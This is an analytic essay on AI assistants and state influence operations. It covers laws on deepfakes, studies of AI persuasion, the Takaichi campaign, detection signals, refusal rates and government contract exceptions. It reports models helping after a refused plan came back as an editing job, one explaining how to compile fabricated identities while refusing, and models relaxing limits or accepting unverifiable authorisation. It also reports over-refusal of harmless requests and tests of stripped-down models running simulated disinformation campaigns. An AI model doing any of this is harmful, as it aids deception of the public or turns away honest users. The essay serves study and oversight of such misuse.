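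In the Lieber Institute's *“Deepfakes” and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Eric Talbot Jensen and Summer Crocket imagine a fake video in which the chief of staff of an army defending a city announces that the attackers have agreed to surrender. The defenders stand down, and the attackers walk into the city and open fire. This is perfidy because the defenders hold their fire believing that the attackers are surrendering. The false news also draws civilians out of their shelters, which may breach the duty of constant care.

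Jensen and Crocket think that a fake order that only redirected troops or supplies would be a lawful ruse. By the same reasoning, the Zelensky video was probably a lawful ruse if Russia made it and meant to spare the soldiers who obeyed. A fake order to kill prisoners would be unlawful because it encourages a war crime. Article 39 forbids using enemy uniforms and insignia to help a military operation, but it isn't obvious whether that covers a uniform in a fake video.

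An assistant can tell most of these orders apart by reading them. It does not need to on ordinary accounts, because both companies' rules bar deceptive impersonation whatever the order tells people to do.

#### An invented atrocity

This request falls into the biggest gap in the law, because an army that invents a massacre to win sympathy abroad doesn't necessarily break any specific rule of the law of war. A video of the invented massacre becomes unlawful if its makers use it to threaten civilians with the same fate, or to encourage revenge on prisoners or an ethnic group. Revenge is a foreseeable result of almost any atrocity video that soldiers see, so the army would have a weak defence in many cases. But a video for viewers on another continent might well be lawful.

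An assistant should still refuse to invent atrocities, because false reports make people doubt true ones, and that harms the victims of real atrocities. Historians think that a false British story from 1917, in which Germans boiled down soldiers' corpses for fat, later made some people slower to believe reports of Nazi extermination camps. The reaction to the Minab photographs suggests that AI has made such doubt much easier to spread.

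### Where the law is stricter than the companies

The companies' rules on deception are stricter than the law for the last three requests, but they would not cover some things the law forbids. An army could ask for captions that correctly name captured soldiers and describe their tearful confessions, then publish them under its own name. This would usually violate the Third Geneva Convention even though it would deceive nobody. A signed, sincere appeal to recruit children into an army would deceive nobody either, but the ICRC lists such propaganda as unlawful. General rules on privacy, violence or child safety might cover these requests, but a provider that serves armies should list them explicitly.

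The law of war is therefore useful as a minimum. An assistant should refuse any message that the law clearly forbids, whatever the government or contract, and it can recognise many such messages from the text alone. But the law works badly as the only limit, because a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" would let a military customer request false reports of troop movements, many forged orders and some invented atrocities, as well as fake Filipino personas in peacetime.

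## How much does AI add to a state's power to persuade?

The harm from fake Filipino personas would depend largely on whether they persuaded anyone. The three positions rest partly on different guesses about how convincing AI can make them. The case for keeping AI out of state persuasion altogether is strong if AI can change the opinion of a whole country, but weak if AI only saves a ministry the price of a translator.

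AI might help a state write better in a foreign language, produce more material, tailor messages to individuals, or hold live conversations. The evidence differs a lot between these four uses, and nobody has yet shown that a state used any of them to shift public opinion on a large scale.

### Language quality

In the first good test, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, each article's main point and some unrelated propaganda as a style guide, and had it write three new versions. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the six topics and, for comparison, gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything.

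Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended point, and without them the difference between GPT-3 and the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant. With an improved prompt and only the best article on each topic, GPT-3 reached 52.7%. This last figure overstates what a propagandist could expect, because the researchers knew from the survey which articles had worked best and a propagandist would have to guess.

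The topics also explain part of the jump of about 20 points. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Few Americans would have had a firm view on that, and people who have just read that something happened will often say that it did. The researchers questioned people straight after they read the article, so the study can't show how long the belief lasted.

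GPT-3 was also compared with writing that wasn't very good. The originals contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes another early experiment, in which 697 people in five English-speaking countries couldn't tell GPT-3's tweets from real ones.

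There is strong evidence that AI can write propaganda about as well as the people some states employ, but much less evidence that better prose persuades more people. AI probably helps most when operators are working in a language they don't speak well. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed people who counter propaganda in Taiwan and people who make or counter it in India. They found that AI helped propagandists work across languages and formats and avoid detection. In India, creators often left their use of AI obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risks.

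### Volume

The best evidence on how AI affects the volume of propaganda comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's output before and after it adopted AI.

Until September 2023 the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, an American opinion site. On 20 September it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including a note that an article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump, as instructed.

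The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. It also drew on a wider range of sources, and its topic variety score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. That score averages the mix of topics within each article, so it is weaker evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects.

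The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, even though the operators had more than doubled their output after the switch. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

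The study covers only one site, where other things may have changed at the same time. It also doesn't report how many people read the articles, most of which were probably filler. The site's successes were more than a dozen invented stories, mainly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated a false claim that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The rewritten news helped by making the site look like a real newspaper, which is useful to a propagandist but very different from persuading people with AI-written arguments.

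More text could also make a few operators look like many people. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT rephrase messages that two American disinformation campaigns had copied and pasted. The new versions kept the meaning but varied the wording, which would make the repetition harder for readers or platforms to spot.

AI agents could add further to a state's power to persuade by joining discussions. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that, just by taking part, agents could change which shared conventions a group of people settled on. The agents had no special role and made no crafted arguments, and to an outsider the result could look like an agreement that people had reached by themselves. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which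 is closer to what a covert operator would want, each participant discussed a topic with three agents. In one version, all three disagreed with the participant throughout. But participants had agreed to join an experiment and had only the three agents to talk to, while a real user can leave the thread or ask a friend.

It is well established that AI increases output. The evidence that the extra output changes more minds is limited and comes from small laboratory studies rather than real campaigns.

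### Tailoring

In experiments, personal targeting adds little to AI's power to persuade, although it worries people more than almost anything else AI can do for propagandists. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, in which 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues.

The researchers tried three ways of tailoring the model's arguments to each person. In the simplest, the model saw the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. In another, they trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age, gender and party. In the third, a second model used the same details to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no version added more than one point. Telling a model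 to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

Smaller studies have mixed results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews studies in which messages matched to people's personalities or values beat generic ones, as well as large studies in which matching had almost no benefit. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. Appeals written for the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so a state that used bad data to target its messages could lose support.

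In these experiments, the researchers chose a position and then tailored the argument for it. A government could instead promise each group something different, as in the earlier example of farmers and city voters, but the experiments didn't test that. The case for banning personal targeting therefore rests more on secrecy and accountability than on any proven power to persuade.

### Live conversation

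The evidence that AI can persuade through conversation is much stronger. In the same British experiments, people who talked with a model changed their views 41% to 52% more than people who read a 200-word message from it. Conversations in which the model relied on facts moved opinion by an average of 10.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

Newer models seem to be more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that two Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as videos made by people, including real campaign adverts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), leading models were more persuasive than the adverts. A state doesn't need the largest model, though. Hackenburg and colleagues raised a small open-weight model's persuasive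 effect from about 6 points to 9 by having a second model select its replies, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

More persuasive AI was also less accurate. When told to concentrate on information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points and get almost 30% of its claims wrong. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to make facts up didn't make it more persuasive.

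In the later contest with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false. If a ministry that means to be honest asks for the most persuasive chatbot it can get and puts its own name on it, it may still spread falsehoods that neither its staff nor its audience notices.

#### How long the effect lasts

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

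It is impressive that a single conversation of about 14 minutes has any lasting effect. But a government that wanted to sustain a shift in public opinion for a year would have to keep talking to people, and we don't know whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or people would get tired of them.

#### From opinions to actions

States often want people to do something rather than just agree. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, giving their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

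The approaches that changed the most minds differed from those that gathered the most signatures. Opinions moved mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A foreign government might therefore find it easier to get sympathisers to act than to win over opponents. If so, knowing whom to contact could matter far more than tailoring the message. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and these results don't show that a chatbot could get someone to attend a demonstration or join a riot.

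#### Whether the label matters

Labels that disclose only that AI wrote a message don't seem to make it less persuasive (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a person or disclosed that it was an AI. So a state may gain little persuasive power by passing its chatbot off as human.

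In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants read that a model was American or Chinese before discussing government surveillance or social media with it. The stated nationality made no difference to how well it persuaded them. But in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a study of 2,144 participants, telling people that the model was politically biased against their side cut its persuasive effect by 23% to 28%.

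If a label naming a government sponsor works like that warning, the disclosure that position one relies on reduces the effect but leaves most of it in place.

### From paid participants to real audiences

In all these experiments, researchers recruit people, usually pay them, and show them the message. A propagandist has no such guaranteed audience online, where most people would scroll past the message.

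Chen and colleagues bought adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a political chatbot. The adverts reached 8,253 users and produced 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages, a rate of less than 1%. They also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advert. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%, so the experts were largely guessing.

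Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that researchers have concentrated on how persuasive messages are, when the number of people who see them matters more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely even ten times as persuasive as an average one. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, similarly expect that most people will keep reading little political news, and that AI will do more to help weaker organisations produce material than to change public opinion.

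The participants are also a poor match for the people that states target. Most of these experiments used American or British adults, who argued about domestic policy or read about foreign affairs in English. We can infer little from the results about a Bolivian reading about Ukraine or a Filipino deciding whether to take a vaccine.

### A worked example

A rough calculation shows why the audience matters so much:

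> people reached × share who read the message × change in opinion among readers = people who change their minds

Suppose a state runs 100 fake accounts, and ten real people see each account's posts in a month. This is a low but plausible estimate. In the "Stop News" operation, OpenAI found that the main X account of a supposed African news outlet had 172 followers, and followers don't see every post. Suppose the state also places one article on a real newspaper's website, where 200,000 people see the headline. Assume that one in five people who see a short post reads it, and that one in twenty who see the headline opens the article.

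GPT-3's articles shifted opinion by 19 points. If that effect fades as the effect of conversations does, about 40% of it, or 7.6 points, would remain after a month. The example lowers this to 5 points because real readers skim, and it uses the same figure for both cases, although that is high for the short posts.

| | 100 unread accounts | One newspaper article |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000 | 200,000 |
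| Share who read it | 20% | 5% |
| Readers | 200 | 10,000 |
| Change in opinion | 5 points | 5 points |
| People who change their minds | 10 | 500 |

The 5-point estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true figure were half a point, the fake accounts would change one mind and the newspaper 50. The ratio would stay the same because it depends only on the number of readers. At 5 points, making the fake accounts' posts twice as persuasive would win over ten more people. Having AI write ten times as many posts for the same thousand people might win over hardly anyone.

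Social media can persuade more people if the account already has an audience. If the "Fish Food" tweet's 150,000 views came from that many different people, it would have changed 1,500 minds under the same assumptions.

A chatbot is more persuasive, but fewer people will talk to it. If the state showed the dollar offer to the same 200,000 people, it would get about 1,770 conversations at the response rate on Meta. Chen and colleagues found that support for an immigration policy was still about 5 points higher some five weeks after a conversation. At that rate, the state would change roughly 90 minds for about $6,400 in adverts and payments.

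The calculation leaves out people who share the article, people who take the opposite view because the article annoys them, and people who see the same claim in several places. It also measures only persuasion, not intimidation or quarrels like the one that followed the Lima hoax.

A readership count also doesn't show how much of the result is due to AI. If an editor accepted an article only because AI had made the English fluent, all 500 of its readers could be attributed to AI. If the state would otherwise have hired a translator, AI saved it the translator's fee. "Bogus Bylines" may be an example of the first case, and DC Weekly, which published copied and pasted articles for two years, is closer to the second.

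A state that controlled a popular assistant would have much less trouble finding listeners, since people would start the conversations themselves. Nyhan and colleagues count this among the more serious risks, because governments that control AI development can build their preferred narratives into the models, which a usage policy for customers does not prevent.

### What the numbers mean for the three positions

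Supporters of position three are right that conversational AI is unusually persuasive. Their case is strongest against ministries running chatbots that argue with citizens one by one, and the evidence for stopping an assistant from polishing a minister's speech is much weaker.

For position one, the example suggests that a provider with limited staff should look hardest for invented journalists who pitch to editors and for customers who already have large audiences. A batch of comments for new accounts to post breaks the same rule but will usually do far less harm.

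The numbers also weaken position two's case for fake personas, because even hundreds of personas would add little unless the military could get people to read their posts.

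## Can an assistant recognise the request, and does refusing matter?

Refusing to help with an influence campaign can be worthwhile even if hardly anyone reads it. But an assistant can refuse only the requests it recognises, and the user may be able to use another model instead. Both problems arose in October 2025, when a user in China asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister.

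### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. In the middle of October the user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help design an operation against her. The draft plan had six parts:

- post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them
- attack her stance on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents
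- use fake accounts and local internet users to stir up anger about the cost of living
- accuse her of far-right leanings
- stir up anger about American tariffs, to draw attention away from Japan's relations with China
- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused, but the same user returned at the end of the month and asked it to polish a status report. The campaign was now running, apparently without OpenAI's models. The report covered the first five parts of the plan but not Inner Mongolia, and it claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) is accurate about the plan, but ChatGPT did edit the user's periodic reports.

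The status report also named a hashtag, roughly "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI's investigators searched for. They found it in small quantities on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, next to memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links. In November a more idiomatic Japanese version appeared. One YouTube channel used both versions with the same video, so the operators had probably corrected their slogan.

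It isn't clear which AI models, if any, the campaign used. In a monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, and with the image-recognition model YOLOv8. OpenAI could not confirm this. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five anti-Takaichi cartoons as AI-generated, but they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

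Almost nobody saw the material. By 28 November, none of the YouTube videos had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the tweets typically got no likes or replies. OpenAI probably missed some posts, because the user said the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

The refusal seems to have changed very little. About two weeks later, the campaign was running on much the same plan, and nothing suggests that the operators dropped Inner Mongolia because ChatGPT refused. The refusal did keep OpenAI's model from designing the operation. The campaign's low reach had more to do with the platforms' removals and with new accounts that had no followers.

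The account helped investigators much more than the refusal helped Takaichi. They used the hashtag to find an X account that had attacked her in November. That X account had also posted nine replies in January to a tweet by the dissident Li Ying, some insulting Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. This connected a campaign against a foreign politician to the harassment of Chinese dissidents. Ben Nimmo told reporters that the operation "revealed a lot about China's strategy for covert influence operations", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

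### Why the work looks ordinary

The Takaichi plan was easy to recognise because the user explained what it was for. Most requests reveal much less about their purpose. An employee of a Russian state outlet had Claude write news tickers, screen captions, voiceover scripts and short headlines, which any television newsroom needs every day. Anthropic confirmed that at least some of this material went on air.

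The Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic gave Claude what looked like personnel work, including job descriptions, contracts and a scoring system for a radio station's staff. A careful reader could see the purpose from the contracts, which required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", but the job descriptions might have come from any radio station.

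Even a whole document can seem harmless. Anthropic linked one operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner. The user had Claude ghost-write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and made sure neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Anyone who read only one speech would probably have taken it for an activist's draft.

Commercial work makes influence operations harder to recognise. A user in Kenya requested tweets in batches of 50, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user followed the same process for Kenyan shops. A model that refused every batch of promotional tweets would refuse a large part of advertising work.

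### What the model can see and what the provider can see

Some requests do give themselves away. Within one conversation, a model can look for:

- instructions to make coordinated posts look spontaneous, as the Kenyan user gave
- several invented people who all hold the same opinion
- a request to remove a state outlet's name from a story, or to present a claim as confirmed after the model has called it unverified
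- a stated purpose, such as discrediting a politician, or the name of a propaganda office
- lists of critics with personal details, or accusations against named people without evidence
- reports on fake accounts or harassment that have already happened

These signals have innocent explanations too. A teacher might want 50 fake tweets for a lesson on spotting them, and a journalist might paste in a leaked status report for translation. The signals are more convincing when several appear together, especially if the user plans to publish the result.

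The provider's investigators aren't limited to one conversation, so they can also look for:

- the same set of instructions in hundreds of sessions, such as the file in the Emirati case that called for dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood around the world
- one person behind many accounts, like the man in Bangladesh with 29
- a refused project that comes back later as an editing job
- matching text under different names, as when LKM's supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other
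- warnings from other companies

None of this is proof either. An honest press office also reuses one set of instructions in hundreds of sessions and sends similar text to many outlets, and a dissident has better reasons than most people to use a VPN. A covert campaign usually differs from these in its use of false identities, which an investigator has to confirm outside the provider's own records.

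### How often models comply

Most of the detailed figures on influence requests, including the 90% and 94% scores mentioned earlier, come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) also describes the company's first test of whether models would run a whole campaign by themselves. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task.

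In September 2026 Anthropic published newer results in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. A system card describes a model's tests at release. The table gives figures for the consumer app, where standing instructions from Anthropic make the model more careful. The first two columns cover 16 subjects, including drugs and violence as well as politics, in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic pooled the languages, so the figures can't show whether Claude is easier to misuse in one language than in another.

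| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Long election conversations handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.53% | 0.34% | 88% |
| Opus 5 | 98.54% | 0.47% | 91% |
| Sonnet 5 | 99.20% | 1.54% | 87% |
| Fable 5 | 99.54% | 0.59% | 93% |

The election scores have margins of error of four to six points, so the ranking in the last column means little. But all four models did worse in long conversations than on single requests. Fable 5.1 is also less careful when developers use it without the app's instructions. In that setup, it handled 94.67% of single harmful requests safely and gave some harmful help on about one in 19.

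The September tests included 160 new conversations about influence operations, ten for each of 16 scenarios. A simulated user asked for things like networks of made-up citizens, profiles of dissidents, or versions of a state's message for new audiences, and gradually revealed the deception. Many of the tasks looked like debugging code or editing copy. Anthropic counted even partial help towards a harmful goal as a failure.

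Reviewers of the test conversations found two recurring weaknesses. The model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In a separate test, it accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, which is another reason to limit position two to verified customers.

Refusal also matters more as models become able to run campaigns alone. To measure this ability, Anthropic takes versions of its models with much of the safety training left out and has them run a several-week campaign on simulated social media platforms, either to discourage people from voting or to inflame divisions in a country. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that this version of Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run an operation on its own. By September the equivalent version of Mythos 5.1, which is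 the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, scored 29.5 out of 32 on the voting campaign and 28.5 on the other. The fully trained models refused both campaigns.

Those scores were so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure improvement. Claude simulated the campaign's targets and also played the user in the long conversations. The tests are therefore useful for comparing Claude models, but a patient, real official with a quota to meet may behave quite differently from a simulated one.

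#### Other companies' models

Tests of other models mostly measure how they handle politically sensitive subjects rather than requests for propaganda. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) compared several models on politically sensitive prompts. Meta's small Llama 8B refused outright most often, while OLMo 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, two other open-weight models, rarely refused. Model size made no difference. The models probably differed because their developers gave them different amounts of safety training, so a state that wants a compliant model can choose one.

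That study found that each model refused at similar rates no matter which country a prompt was about. But *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that four newer Chinese models refused far more often in English when the subject was China.

| Model | Refused, subject is China | Refused, subject is foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% |
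| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% |

The two studies used different models and prompts, so both results may be right. If the newer study's rates carry over to propaganda, an official in China who wanted text about a Japanese politician, as in the Takaichi case, would seldom get a refusal from three of the four models, while a critic writing about Chinese politics usually would.

### Refusing the wrong people

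A journalist may need a propaganda video translated, a researcher may need sample posts to train a detector, and a press officer may need 20 versions of one announcement. Any of them can look like a covert operator from a single request. None of these tests measures refusals by profession, so they don't show how often Claude refuses journalists.

The general refusal rates are encouragingly low. Without the app's instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test. On a separate set of political prompts, many of which asked for arguments or persuasive writing, it refused 2.1%, while its predecessor, Mythos 5, refused 5.1%.

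Even if wrongful refusals are rare, refusals can affect more honest users than dishonest ones. Anthropic's midterm figures imply nearly 3,000 political conversations for every one that broke its election rules. If the app wrongly refused 0.34% of them, it would turn away about ten honest users for every rule-breaker. The real number should be lower, because most political questions are much milder than the test prompts. But a model that refused only slightly more often would soon harm ordinary users more than propagandists.

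The user's language can also affect whether a model refuses. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures in several languages. Two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, refused very often in Russian, which may reflect censorship aimed at readers in Russia. Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, and Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic. These counts include answers in which the model didn't recognise the politician, so some were not really refusals. Still, a reporter who works in Arabic or Chinese may get less help than a colleague who asks the same thing in English.

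### If another model will do the work

The Takaichi campaign is good evidence for the substitution argument, which holds that a refusal only moves the work to another model. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) showed that small models on ordinary hardware can write coherent political messages in the voice of a chosen persona. The design of the persona affected the results more than the choice of model. Olejnik concludes that defenders should focus less on restricting access to models and more on detecting campaigns and the networks that coordinate them.

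This argument leaves several things out, but it is hard to dispute for comments and translations. A state with hundreds of paid operators can easily run a free model, and GPT-3 could already write propaganda about as well as professionals.

People work hard to keep their access to commercial assistants. The user in China kept bringing reports to ChatGPT even though the user said colleagues had DeepSeek and Qwen. The Iranian institutions and the man in Bangladesh also went to a lot of trouble to keep using Claude. They must have thought the commercial assistants were better or easier to use than the free ones. Losing access therefore makes an operation at least somewhat more expensive, more laborious or lower in quality. The first Takaichi hashtag was in unidiomatic Japanese, which a stronger assistant might well have corrected.

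Model quality probably matters most when the model runs the whole campaign. In Anthropic's simulated voting campaign, the version of Mythos 5.1 without full safety training scored 29.5, while the equivalent version of the weaker Sonnet 5 scored 18.5. An operator who has to use a weaker model may therefore get a clearly worse campaign. The stronger model's advantage is temporary, since free models keep improving.

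Delaying an operation can help when timing matters. A false polling date is useless the day after the vote, and a rumour meant to start a riot depends on the public mood at the time. But a two-week delay made no visible difference to the campaign against Takaichi.

A refusal can also make the result less dangerous even when the user carries on. After Claude declined to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, the user turned to anonymous sources. The story was still propaganda, but it was less likely to get a particular person arrested or killed.

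Refusing can also deprive investigators of evidence. OpenAI learned about the "cyber special operations" because the user kept asking ChatGPT for help with paperwork. If ChatGPT had refused the first status report, the user might have taken the rest to DeepSeek, and OpenAI might never have learned of the hashtag. This is a good reason for investigators to look into an account soon after the model refuses a serious request, before the user leaves. It doesn't justify training a model to help so that investigators can watch, because the model would then be doing real work for people who harass dissidents.

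Providers can also make it harder for influence operations to switch between commercial assistants by sharing tips. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI tipped it off about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. Such tips can help providers catch a marketing firm that moves from one subscription to another, though not police in China who run a model on their own computer.

Finally, a provider is responsible for what its own model does. A printer who refuses to print forged ballot papers has done the right thing even if the shop next door prints them. If every provider accepted the argument that refusing is pointless because another assistant would help, covert operators could use any of the best assistants, and each company would blame the others. But providers are also responsible for the honest people they turn away.

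So the substitution argument is a weak objection to refusing a request like the Takaichi plan, because an honest user would hardly ever send one. It is a much stronger objection to refusing an ambiguous translation, because a state can get the translation elsewhere in seconds, while a reporter on a deadline may lose an hour.

### Six ways to respond

An assistant can do more than help or refuse. Suppose a user asks for a newspaper article, in the voice of a local farmer, praising a new dam that a foreign government paid for. The user might be the farmer's daughter, a novelist or a contractor for that government.

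| Response | What happens with the dam article | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full help | The assistant writes it as asked | It may have invented a witness for a government |
| Help if the sponsor is disclosed | It adds a line saying who paid | The user can delete the line |
| Help with the honest part | It sets out the facts about the dam without the farmer | A contractor can add the farmer later |
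| A question about purpose | It asks who will sign the article and who is paying | The user can lie |
| Refusal | It declines | It turns away the farmer's daughter |
| Human review | The provider's staff examine the account | It takes time, and strangers read private drafts |

The assistant's best first step is to ask a question, because the answer determines which of the other responses makes sense. A contractor can lie, but the next request may expose the lie. Someone who claims to be helping her father and then asks for six more farmers has given the assistant a good reason to stop. Anthropic has observed Claude Sonnet 5 asking what an item is for before starting work. Questioning every translation would be tiresome, so the assistant should ask only when the answer could change what it does.

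If the user says that the government is paying and a real farmer will sign, the assistant can agree to write the text only if it includes a line disclosing the payment. It can't stop the user from deleting that line afterwards, but a user who asks the assistant to remove it very likely wants to hide the payment.

Helping with only the honest part of a request works when that part is useful by itself. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user wanted a scene for a novel in which someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling places. Fable 5.1 engaged with the scene but left out the caller's script, which would have worked as well on real voters. In another test, it helped with the legitimate messages for a social media campaign but refused to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

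The same approach can go wrong. When a user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with fabricated identities, the model kept refusing but explained in passing how to compile one. A short refusal would have been safer. Partial help also makes little sense when the remaining work is itself deceptive, as it would be if an assistant declined to invent the farmer but polished the contractor's version of him.

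Human review is better suited to patterns of requests than to single odd ones. The provider's staff should need a strong reason to look inside an account, because the drafts in it may belong to a journalist with a source to protect. Urgent work that appears honest shouldn't have to wait for review. An assistant can translate an evacuation warning straight away and leave any questions about the account until later.

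The Takaichi status report warranted both refusal and review. It described a deception campaign already under way, so it had no honest part an assistant could have helped with, and a line naming the sponsor would have made no sense in an internal document. An assistant following the full version of position three might have accepted the request, since a report to a superior isn't written to persuade the public. An assistant following position one would have refused because the accounts were fake, and one following position two would have refused because of who ran them. A reviewer who compared the report with the October refusal would have seen that the user had gone ahead with the plan, and would have had a hashtag to search for while the campaign was only days old.

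## Who checks a government that is the customer?

A reviewer could have caught the Takaichi status report because OpenAI's staff can look inside a suspicious account. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't read the prompts that the U.S. Department of War sends to Claude, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The department's version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the tool that records them can't block anything.

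If a psychological operations unit asked this version of Claude for fake personas, only the model's training could block the request when it was made. Whether the unit had broken any rule would depend on its contract.

### How a government exception works

In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it had written contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, including identifying covert influence campaigns. All other restrictions stayed in force, and Anthropic specifically mentioned those on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

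Anthropic's support page on exceptions said much the same. Both texts gave intelligence analysis as an example of an exception, so neither ruled out other exceptions.

Anthropic's current usage policy is vaguer. It no longer gives an example, and the clause that lets Anthropic tailor restrictions for governments doesn't exclude the universal rules on deception, so Anthropic could in principle relax those too.

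The exceptions have already grown. In October 2025 a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2025) that Anthropic planned to let defence customers carry out cyber operations with a human in the loop, get recommendations based on foreign intelligence, and generate material for war games and training. By January 2026 the terms for the military's partner platforms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

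That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 announcement, unless Anthropic never considered an authorised American cyberattack "malicious". A company that reads its rules this way could also decide that an authorised American influence campaign isn't a "disinformation campaign", and the public would have no way of knowing.

Much of what outsiders know about the military terms came out because Anthropic went to court. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes a government addendum that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and domestic mass surveillance, "among other things". The description doesn't name the other prohibitions, so readers can't tell from it whether the addendum covered propaganda.

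Some government customers buy Claude on much more ordinary terms. Anthropic's published terms for sales through the reseller Carahsoft bind customers to its usage policy and require them to answer reasonable questions about who they are and how they use Claude. A military unit on a classified network does not have to explain itself to the provider in this way.

### The dispute with the Department of War

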